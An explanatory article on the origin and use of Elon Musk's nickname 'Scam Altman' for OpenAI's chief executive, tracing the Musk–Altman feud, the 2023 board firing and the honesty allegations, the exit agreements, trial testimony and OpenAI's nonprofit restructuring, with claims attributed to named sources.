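# "Scam Altman": the insult for OpenAI's chief executive and the distrust behind it

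## What does "Scam Altman" mean, and who uses it?

"Scam Altman" is a derogatory pun on the name of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, has posted it on his social network, X, since at least February 2025. He uses it to accuse Altman of dishonesty, above all of turning a charity into a business for private gain. OpenAI calls that charge baseless and says Musk wants to derail a rival. Altman has mostly replied with jokes.

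Altman, born in 1985, dropped out of Stanford University in 2005. He helped lead Loopt, a location services start-up, and then Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that funds and advises young companies. Morris (2021) wrote that he was a "kingmaker of the tech world" until he left Y Combinator in 2019, and an early investor in Reddit, Airbnb and Instacart. Other investors paid attention to the projects he backed.

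OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders included Altman, Musk and Greg Brockman, now the company's president. They promised to develop AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI later put its commercial work into a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The restructuring completed in October 2025 turned that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit now holds a stake in the corporation.

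Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, says he gave OpenAI roughly $38 million in its early years. He left its board in 2018, and Business Today's *Scam Altman, Greg Stockman* (2026) reports that the two sides disagree about why. Musk says that Altman and Brockman deceived him about their intentions, while OpenAI says that he demanded full control, proposed a merger with Tesla and left when his colleagues refused. In 2023 he founded the AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and in 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman. Musk was therefore writing about a competitor in every post described below, and for most of the period he was also writing about an opponent in court.

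### The pun and its early record

"Scam Altman" adds a "c" to Sam and leaves the surname intact, so the target is clear. People who use the name don't specify a victim or a lie, which makes it very easy to reuse. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Musk attached it to at least four different complaints. The lack of a specific accusation also leaves Altman with little to rebut.

Fortune's reporter on the feud has three times likened Musk's names for Altman to those Donald Trump gives his opponents. *Elon Musk is ratcheting up his attacks on his old partner* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) made the comparison about an earlier name, "Swindly Sam". That name closely follows Trump's usual pattern of putting an insulting adjective before a first name, as in "Crooked Hillary". In "Scam Altman", the insult replaces the first name. Musk has since used "Scam" alone, as though it were Altman's name.

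Someone on Reddit, X or Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, may well have made the joke before Musk did, but web searches turn up no dated example from any of those sites before February 2025. Search engines cover old posts badly, so this is weak evidence that Musk coined the name and better evidence that he made it famous. In June 2024, *Sam Altman / Sama*, an entry in Know Your Meme's catalogue of internet jokes, introduced him as "also known as Sama", his handle on X.

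Dated examples also don't show the name spreading in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman on the 17th and he returned within five days. Online opinion seems to have been on his side at the time. In *Sam Altman's fall from grace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalled that the story that November had been "how everybody loved Sam". Marcus wrote, apparently in the spring of 2024, that Altman was trending on X again and nearly every comment was hostile. Marcus is a persistent critic of Altman, and he offered a handful of posts rather than a count.

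One writer did play on Altman's first name that week. In *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, Roberts (2023) remarked that a start-up led by a man named Sam had blown up for the second November running. The other was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury had convicted of fraud earlier that month. Roberts made no pun on "scam", and the parallel soon weakened, because FTX had gone bankrupt, whereas OpenAI had its chief executive back two days after the column appeared.

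Musk was not the first to apply the word "scam" to one of Altman's ventures. The oldest dated examples concern cryptocurrency and not AI.

### Worldcoin

Altman says he conceived of Worldcoin in 2019. The project aims to give every person on earth some digital money and a way to prove online that they are human. Tools for Humanity develops it, and Altman chaired that company when OpenAI fired him in 2023. Schwartz (2023), in *Sam Altman’s role ‘not expected to change’ at eyeball-scanning crypto startup Worldcoin*, reported that the upheaval at OpenAI was not expected to affect that position.

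As Chow (2023) explained in *What to Know About Worldcoin and the Controversy Around It*, the Worldcoin project scans a person's iris with a metal orb, converts the scan into a cryptographic code and issues a digital credential called the World ID. To log in to a website, the holder uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true (here, "I am a unique human") without revealing anything else. In many countries outside the United States, the project also offered each new user 25 units of its own cryptocurrency, WLD, worth about $60 in August 2023. By then it claimed more than two million sign-ups.

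Much of the suspicion concerned money. Altman hoped that WLD might one day provide a basic income, and when CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, asked how, he answered that "new token-buyers is how it gets paid for, effectively". Sceptics had already objected to similar reasoning in April 2022, when members of the web forum MetaFilter discussed the project in a thread called *Do Not Taunt Happy Fun Orb* (2022). One thought it "quite possible the whole thing is just another crypto scam" and named Altman among the financiers; another called it a scam outright. A third ridiculed the claim by Alex Blania, Altman's co-founder, that handing out a token widely would raise its price. Blania had rejected as "just very wrong" the idea that Worldcoin was collecting eye scans in return for money that might prove worthless.

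Reporters raised more specific complaints. According to Chow, MIT Technology Review found evidence in 2022 that Worldcoin had used deceptive methods to recruit people in Indonesia, Kenya and Chile, such as giving Spanish speakers terms of service in English. The Worldcoin Foundation replied that the article contained inaccurate information and took a narrow view of a very early stage of the work. When Kenya suspended the project in August 2023, the foundation blamed overwhelming demand and said it would work with local regulators. In response to privacy concerns, Worldcoin says it deletes the biometric data on the orb after processing. Blania acknowledged the risk of stolen logins and black-market sales, telling Bloomberg that "of course there will be fraud."

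ZachXBT, an anonymous investigator of cryptocurrency fraud, tied all this to Musk's nickname. He had called WLD "the biggest scam token of the bull run" in July 2024. On 27 April 2026 he commented under one of Musk's posts about "Scam Altman", according to *Elon Musk Calls Sam Altman ‘Scam’*, which JBizNews reposted from the news service Benzinga. His main accusation was that WLD had launched with a "predatory low float". In a low-float launch, only a small part of the total supply trades at first, so modest buying can push the price up, while insiders hold large allotments that they can sell later. ZachXBT alleged that insiders had been selling regularly in private deals. He also said that offering tokens for scans preyed on people in poor countries and had created a black market in verified World IDs at $5 to $15 each.

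The foundation's answers quoted above date from 2023 and respond to other critics, so they do not address the point about insider sales. WLD debuted at $7.50, and Okoth (2026), in *Worldcoin Prices Dips As Sam Altman’s Trust Crisis Deepens*, put it at about 24 cents in early April 2026, roughly 3% of its debut price. But a token can lose nearly all its value without anyone cheating, so the fall in price alone does not show whether anyone cheated here.

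Musk may have picked up the word "scam" from criticism of Worldcoin, but this is a guess. People were calling Worldcoin, an Altman project, a scam almost three years before Musk's first dated use of the pun. However, none of his posts quoted in the press mentions Worldcoin. His complaint is about OpenAI, and he tried "swindler" and "Swindly" before "scam", which rhymes with "Sam".

### Musk's posts and Altman's replies

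"Swindly Sam" dates from late 2024. Musk had just expanded his lawsuit, in which he called OpenAI a "market-paralyzing gorgon", and was asking a judge to stop the company from becoming fully for-profit. In October he had told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he did not trust Altman and did not want someone untrustworthy to control the most powerful AI. Musk was also running xAI and had gained great influence with President-elect Trump. Altman was courting the incoming administration through other contacts.

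In January 2025 Musk and Altman clashed over Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres. Musk said the backers did not have the money. Altman first called him the most inspiring entrepreneur of the age, then wrote that what is good for the country is not always best for Musk's companies.

The earliest datable use of the exact pun "Scam Altman" came the next month. On 10 February 2025, news broke that a group of investors led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Within hours, Altman turned the offer down on X and proposed to buy Twitter instead, "for $9.74 billion if you want". The price was a tenth of Musk's bid, a joke about X, formerly Twitter, having lost much of its value since Musk bought it in 2022. Musk replied "swindler". In a separate post he wrote "Scam Altman" above a video of Altman telling a US committee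 hearing that he held no equity in OpenAI, according to City AM's *Musk brands Altman a ‘swindler’ after OpenAI rejects $100bn bid*.

Altman answered on television rather than on X, telling Bloomberg that OpenAI was not for sale and that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor. When the interviewer asked whether the bid came from insecurity about xAI, Altman replied, "Probably his whole life is from a position of insecurity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says Elon Musk is not a happy person*). He added that he felt for Musk. These remarks did not address the video, and Musk had not said what he thought it proved.

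On 19 June 2025 Musk posted "Scam Altman" again, with only a link, after the release of the OpenAI Files, a report on concerns about the company's governance, profit model and safety practices. The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk reignites feud with Sam Altman after OpenAI controversy surfaces* records no reply from Altman. xAI was still selling Grok in competition with ChatGPT, but the grievance had changed since February, when the name accompanied a clip about Altman's personal stake. It now concerned how he ran the company.

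Musk's longest version came on 27 April 2026, as jury selection began in Musk v. Altman at the federal court in Oakland, and this time he made specific allegations that a court could examine. OpenAI had posted that the lawsuit was a "baseless and jealous bid to derail a competitor" and that it looked forward to questioning Musk under oath. Musk replied, "Scam Altman and Greg Stockman stole a charity. Full stop." The second name is a pun on Brockman's, which Musk explained by saying that Brockman had received tens of billions of dollars in stock. He also said that "Scam" had taken a share of dozens of side deals involving OpenAI and would get stock of his own once the case was over. According to Business Today's summary, OpenAI answered that Musk had left after losing a power struggle, and that his $38 million was a donation, which it had spent on its mission.

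Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026) reported that before opening statements the next morning, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked both sides to control their "propensity to use social media to make things worse outside this courtroom". Musk said that he had only responded to what OpenAI's leaders had posted about the case. That fairly describes the exchange on 27 April, but by then he had been using the nickname for fourteen months. Altman had also taunted Musk, writing two months earlier that he was excited to get him under oath and adding "Christmas in April!" Nusca's *Judge to Altman and Musk* (2026) reported that the judge proposed a "clean slate" from that day and that Musk, Altman and Brockman all agreed.

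In May the jury found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, known as the statute of limitations. He said he would appeal, and by July he was posting the nickname again.

On Friday 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, alleging that they had stolen trade secrets to help OpenAI build hardware. OpenAI said it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". Musk wrote "Scam Altman strikes again" and, minutes later, that Altman "takes scamming to a whole new level". By the end of the weekend he had called Altman a scammer more than half a dozen times, according to The Next Web's *‘Scam Altman’*. Apple was alleging theft from a competitor, which is different from a scam, and no court had yet considered the claim. By then Musk could apply the word to almost any bad news about OpenAI.

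Altman replied on the Saturday by accusing Musk of overselling in turn: "homeboy you're the one selling public market investors on short-term space datacenters". SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI earlier in the year, had raised a record $75 billion in June in its first public share sale, and its plan to put data centres in orbit was part of what it was offering investors. X counted more than 11 million views of Altman's post. Musk answered that launches would begin in 2027 and invited Altman along, "if your parole officer approves". The parole remark was merely an insult, as the only trial between the two had been a civil one, which Musk had lost. Musk then accused Altman of stealing Apple's phone technology as well as the "open source AI charity".

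Altman also responded by promoting GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released that week, one day after Musk's company announced Grok 4.5. He wrote that Sol looked like the world's best model on many benchmarks, but that even better proof was that "elon is obsessed with me again". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*, pointed out that OpenAI had itself filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. Both men therefore had investors to impress and a financial reason to make the other look dishonest. The press spread the nickname beyond X. The French technology site Clubic left it untranslated in the headline of *« Scam Altman »* (2026), which compared the quarrel to a school playground.

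The quarrel continued after July. On 28 August OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a maker of coding tools that SpaceX had just bought in a $60 billion deal. It proposed 12 November as the cut-off date and said Musk's companies had a history of breaking contracts. Musk wrote that he could not care less. *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, quotes him calling Altman and Brockman "untrustworthy" and repeating that they "stole an open source nonprofit", but it quotes no nickname.

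In an interview with Vanity Fair, Altman said he answers Musk because once in a while you have to "punch a bully back in the nose". He also said that AI companies needed to cooperate on safety, and that he would "of course" still work with Musk. *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a ‘Bully’* (Welch, 2026) reported the interview on 5 October.

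## Why did OpenAI's board and former staff say they could not trust him?

OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023 because, they said, he had not been honest with them. Three of the four, along with the company's former technology chief, have since repeated that charge under oath. Most of their complaints are that Altman left things out or told different people different things. Others are that he resisted the people whose job was to supervise him. Only a few are about money, though a scam usually means a trick to get someone's money. Altman denies that he tried to deceive the board and blames misunderstandings and a breakdown in trust.

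### The 2023 firing

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole company and could dismiss its chief executive. One member was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. He testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the firing, but it had not seemed feasible. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession.

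Sutskever took his concerns to the three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. One of them, probably D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

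Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who had supplied most or all of the screenshots. Sutskever also wrote that the start-up programme Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was repeating what another executive had told her, and he did not check it with that executive. Y Combinator's leaders have said they did not fire Altman and only asked him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*. The lies Sutskever alleged included Altman telling him and a colleague "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever did not withdraw the accusation. He did say he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that an inexperienced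 board had rushed the process.

The directors removed Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), they said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples. They named Murati interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and Brockman then quit the company.

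Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but nearly all of the roughly 800 signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return. Good Morning America reported that Microsoft, a major investor, had announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman. The letter shows how badly the staff wanted Altman back, but it is weaker evidence of whether they thought him honest, because employees with equity also stood to lose money if the company collapsed.

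On 19 November the board replaced Murati, who had been working to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. That weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of both companies, and Sutskever opposed the merger. He recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, Toner replied that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission.

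Sutskever disagreed with her, and he signed the letter asking for Altman's return because he wanted to save the company from destruction, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Sutskever expressed regret at the time over his part in the firing, which Altman's supporters can fairly cite. But he regretted what the firing had done to OpenAI, and he has not said that the memo was wrong.

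The board agreed on 21 November to take Altman back. He later testified that he was "willing to run back into the burning building", but only if a "stable" board that "would work with me" replaced the old directors, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI announced an initial board of three: D'Angelo, who stayed on, the economist Larry Summers, and the technology executive Bret Taylor as chairman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. For anyone worried about control, the most important fact is that the directors used their legal power to dismiss their chief executive, yet he returned within five days and most of them left the board.

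### The law firm's review and Toner's account

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of the findings but not the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted.

Both sides can find support in that summary. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, and that its public statement accurately described its reasons. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers or business partners. That last finding counts in Altman's favour,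 because investors and customers would be the most likely victims of a scam in the ordinary sense.

The summary does not settle whether Altman lied to the directors. They could have been mistaken about him even if the account of why they fired him is accurate, and outsiders cannot check the underlying report. The committee was also not entirely detached, since Taylor and Summers had both joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said under oath that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

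Toner gave the first detailed public examples in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She accused Altman of withholding information for years and, in some cases, of "outright lying to the board". She said the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" when it launched in November 2022. In October 2023 she published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said Altman then began lying to other directors to get her off the board, while they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. Hetzner reported these remarks in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024) and received no comment from OpenAI.

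On the same podcast, Toner also said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes and had not told it that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI has said that his ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it. Taylor, replying for OpenAI, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and he cited WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not prompted the firing.

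Shivon Zilis, another former director, later gave some support to Toner's complaint about ChatGPT. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis is not a neutral witness, as she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Sutskever said in his deposition that he thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish a paper like Toner's, and that he had at one point supported removing her. This helps Altman a little, because it shows he was not alone in wanting her gone, but it does not refute the charge that he lied to bring it about.

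Only the complaint about the Startup Fund involves money, and even there Toner's objection was that Altman had not told the board. The complaints about the ChatGPT launch and the accounts of safety processes are about candour. The alleged campaign against Toner is also about control, since she was one of the people supervising him.

### The exit agreements

Money was more directly involved in the exit agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign until May 2024. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the agreements that month. They were the reason so few former employees had criticised the company in public.

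People leaving OpenAI often held vested equity, a share in the company's value that they had already earned. Under the separation letter, they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep it, giving up certain rights to sue. A non-disparagement clause in the papers also banned them from criticising OpenAI for life, and they could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars, according to the Vox report as quoted by Futurism. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

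Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, refused to sign the agreement and remained free to criticise OpenAI. He said he had given up his equity to do so. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, signed, and wrote in May 2024 that he had done so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". The agreement was itself secret, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees who stayed silent were satisfied with OpenAI or were bound by the agreement.

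Altman responded on X on 18 May, soon after the first Vox story. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity and said it should never have been there. He took the blame, called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the statement.

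Four days later Vox published company documents that cast doubt on that last sentence. Gizmodo reported that Altman had signed incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023, and that he and other senior executives had signed documents giving OpenAI this hold over former employees' equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline. In a message to staff leaked to Vox, Kwon said that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote, as quoted by Hasnain.

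Altman signed the papers, but he may not have read or remembered this clause, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, filed a declaration in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 in which he called Altman "a person of low integrity" and wrote that Altman had lied to employees about "the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in the practice, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

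After the Vox reports, OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, except where the clauses bound both sides, and said it would not cancel vested equity. Altman invited former staff who were worried about their agreements to contact him. The agreements are the clearest case of OpenAI using money to pressure people, because it threatened to take away pay that employees had earned unless they stayed silent. The company has admitted that the terms were wrong. There is still a dispute over what Altman knew, which is again about his candour.

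### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word article in the New Yorker called "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" They discussed it later that month in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz's *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). For the article, they interviewed dozens of people, including Altman, and drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. They described the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever and Amodei now run companies that compete with OpenAI.

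Before OpenAI, senior employees at Loopt, Altman's first company, reportedly asked its board to remove him because he was not open with them. At OpenAI, he allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved GPT-4, but the claim turned out to be misleading when a director asked for the paperwork. He also allegedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun a major project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at any intellectual task, and asked for government money to respond, but produced no evidence when officials requested it. If this is accurate, it is one of the few allegations in which a false statement would have been used to seek money, although Gizmodo's summary does not mention any payment.

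Amodei had helped write a promise into OpenAI's charter that if another group came close to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. He reportedly accused Altman of misleading him about a provision in the 2019 Microsoft deal that would have overridden this promise. The charter was meant to limit what the company could do, so the accusation concerned control of OpenAI as well as Altman's candour.

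Microsoft executives told the reporters that Altman had "misrepresented, distorted, renegotiated, reneged on agreements". One senior executive, whom the article did not name, saw "a small but real chance" that people would eventually remember Altman as a "scammer" on the level of Bernie Madoff or Sam Bankman-Fried, who both went to prison for multibillion-dollar frauds. The remark is a guess about Altman's future reputation and implies that this outcome is unlikely. The complaint about broken agreements is more useful, because business partners can lose money that way, but readers cannot test it without names or particular deals. Altman gave his fullest public answer to accusations of this kind in court a month later.

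### Under oath

Musk's lawyers made Altman's honesty a central theme of the trial. In early May, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the case would depend on whom the jurors believed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). The verdict was based on Musk's missed deadline, so it did not settle whose account of Altman was true.

The former directors added detail to the existing charges. Toner said in video testimony that the firing had "no one single cause", and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" stemming from his behaviour. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. Jurors also heard a former director blame him for a "toxic culture of lying", as Atkins reported in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of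 Lying,' Jury Told* (2026).

Murati's testimony matters more because it concerns something Altman told her directly. She testified that he said OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models for safety. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", Futurism reported. Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, but he knew of it only second-hand. The New Yorker reported that when Murati checked with the company's general counsel, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Her testimony and the lawyer's reply make this one of the best-supported allegations against Altman, although he may have misunderstood the advice rather than lied. Murati also worked to get him reinstated in 2023, so she evidently did not think his conduct made him unfit to return. She now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab.

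Sutskever repeated his accusation on 11 May and said that Altman's conduct did not help with any "grand goal", such as building AGI safely. He too runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, but he valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). That stake gave him good reason not to damage OpenAI or its chief executive, which makes his testimony more credible than a typical competitor's.

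Altman took the stand the next day. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, began his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. When Molo asked whether he didn't know, Altman replied, "I'll just amend my answer to yes," according to Futurism. Molo then put it to him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman said, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) records. He said he was not aware of what the four former colleagues had told the court, but that he disagreed with their assessments. As for 2023, he called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco reported in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*

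Molo also pressed Altman on control, producing a message from the 2017 negotiations over OpenAI's structure. In it, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they had not trusted his judgement and asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". Altman now heads both the nonprofit and the company it is supposed to oversee, so Molo asked whether he could fire himself if he misbehaved. After resisting the question for some time, Altman replied half-jokingly, "I have no present intent of doing so," but did not explain who would restrain him.

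The questions about money concerned what Altman owned and whether he had disclosed it. In 2023 he told a Senate committee that he held no equity in OpenAI, apparently the same testimony that Musk posted with the nickname in February 2025. Altman confirmed in court that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, which Molo said he should have mentioned to the senators. Musk's lawyers also listed Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, including the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion energy company Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Altman replied that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stepped aside from decisions where appropriate. His answer to the Senate was incomplete, and his outside investments give him a possible reason to favour some of OpenAI's suppliers, but neither fact shows that he cheated anyone out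 of money.

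## Did OpenAI's leaders "steal a charity"?

No court has decided whether they did. The charity still exists and formally controls the company. It also owns about a quarter of the company, a stake worth more than $200 billion at OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion. But it gave up its claim to all profits above a cap, and largely the same people sit on the charity's board and the company's. Whether anyone took something from the charity depends on what that claim was worth and whether the charity controls the company in practice. The jury in Musk's lawsuit decided neither question because it found that he had sued too late.

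### How OpenAI's structure changed

The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit corporation in Delaware in December 2015. A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may pay its staff well, sell services and own businesses, but its assets must serve the purpose it was created for. Musk bases his charge largely on the promise in OpenAI's founding certificate that its technology would benefit the public and that the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person".

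In March 2019 OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and it created a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could share in the profits up to a limit. For the first investors the cap was 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and another $10 billion in 2023.

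In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would hold shares in it and run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that the nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business under this plan. *November update*, by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan, describes the resulting charity as having "no explicit connection to AI safety or security".

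OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and said the nonprofit would stay in charge. OpenAI's chairman, Taylor, later promised in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would also receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation. Taylor (2025) valued that stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. The foundation will get more if the company reaches a valuation milestone. Microsoft took 27%, worth around $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, according to Fortune (2025). Other investors and current and former employees hold the remaining 47% or so.

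The restructuring also abolished the profit caps. Whether this was a good deal for the nonprofit depends on how large OpenAI becomes. If the company does well by ordinary standards, a quarter of it is probably worth more than the profits above the caps would have been. But OpenAI says it is trying to build AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If it succeeded, profits could far exceed the caps. The nonprofit would have received nearly all of the excess under the old rules, but most of it now goes to other shareholders. Critics objected so strongly to losing the caps because they were written for that case.

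Altman defended the change in a letter to employees in May 2025. He wrote that capped profits had made sense when it looked like one AGI project might dominate, but no longer did in "a world of many great AGI companies". He called the new arrangement a simpler structure, not a sale.

### The attorneys general's conditions

State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, because a charity has no owners who could sue if its managers misused the money. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of those states, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had authority over OpenAI. Jennings reviewed the plan for more than a year. Her office hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser, and one of her stated aims was that the nonprofit "be treated fairly" in the deal, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General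 Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

She then issued a conditional statement of no objection. Only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The corporation must share the nonprofit's mission and put public safety ahead of shareholders' interests, and the nonprofit keeps access to OpenAI's research and intellectual property, according to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can block new product releases. OpenAI also agreed that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the corporation's board, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

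According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, the nonprofit's directors must also check in with the attorneys general every six months, and the corporation's senior staff must do so every quarter. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before restricting the nonprofit's powers, and both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court.

These terms are much stronger than what OpenAI first proposed. Page Hedley, a former employee who had helped organise the campaign to block the restructuring, saw "silver linings" in the safety committee's power and in a rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The nonprofit's board did try once, when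 it fired Altman in 2023, but his quick return tends to support Weissman's view. Two separate directors would also be a small minority, since all the other members could sit on both boards.

Still, the review is the closest thing to an official answer to Musk's charge. Two public officials whose job is to protect charitable assets examined the deal and chose not to fight it. Their decision is some evidence that the nonprofit was not robbed in October 2025. But it isn't a ruling that the price was fair, and it offers little evidence about what OpenAI's leaders did in earlier years.

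### Altman's equity and the OpenAI Files

An accusation of theft implies that somebody gained, and Altman has long said that he owns none of OpenAI. He said so most famously at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, when Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and said, "I have no equity in OpenAI."

Altman held no shares directly, only an interest through a Y Combinator fund, which he later confirmed in court. OpenAI's web page about its structure had by then disclosed that interest, describing the fund's investment as small and made before Altman worked at OpenAI full-time. So the statement was literally defensible, but it was incomplete, and even a small early investment could be worth a great deal now.

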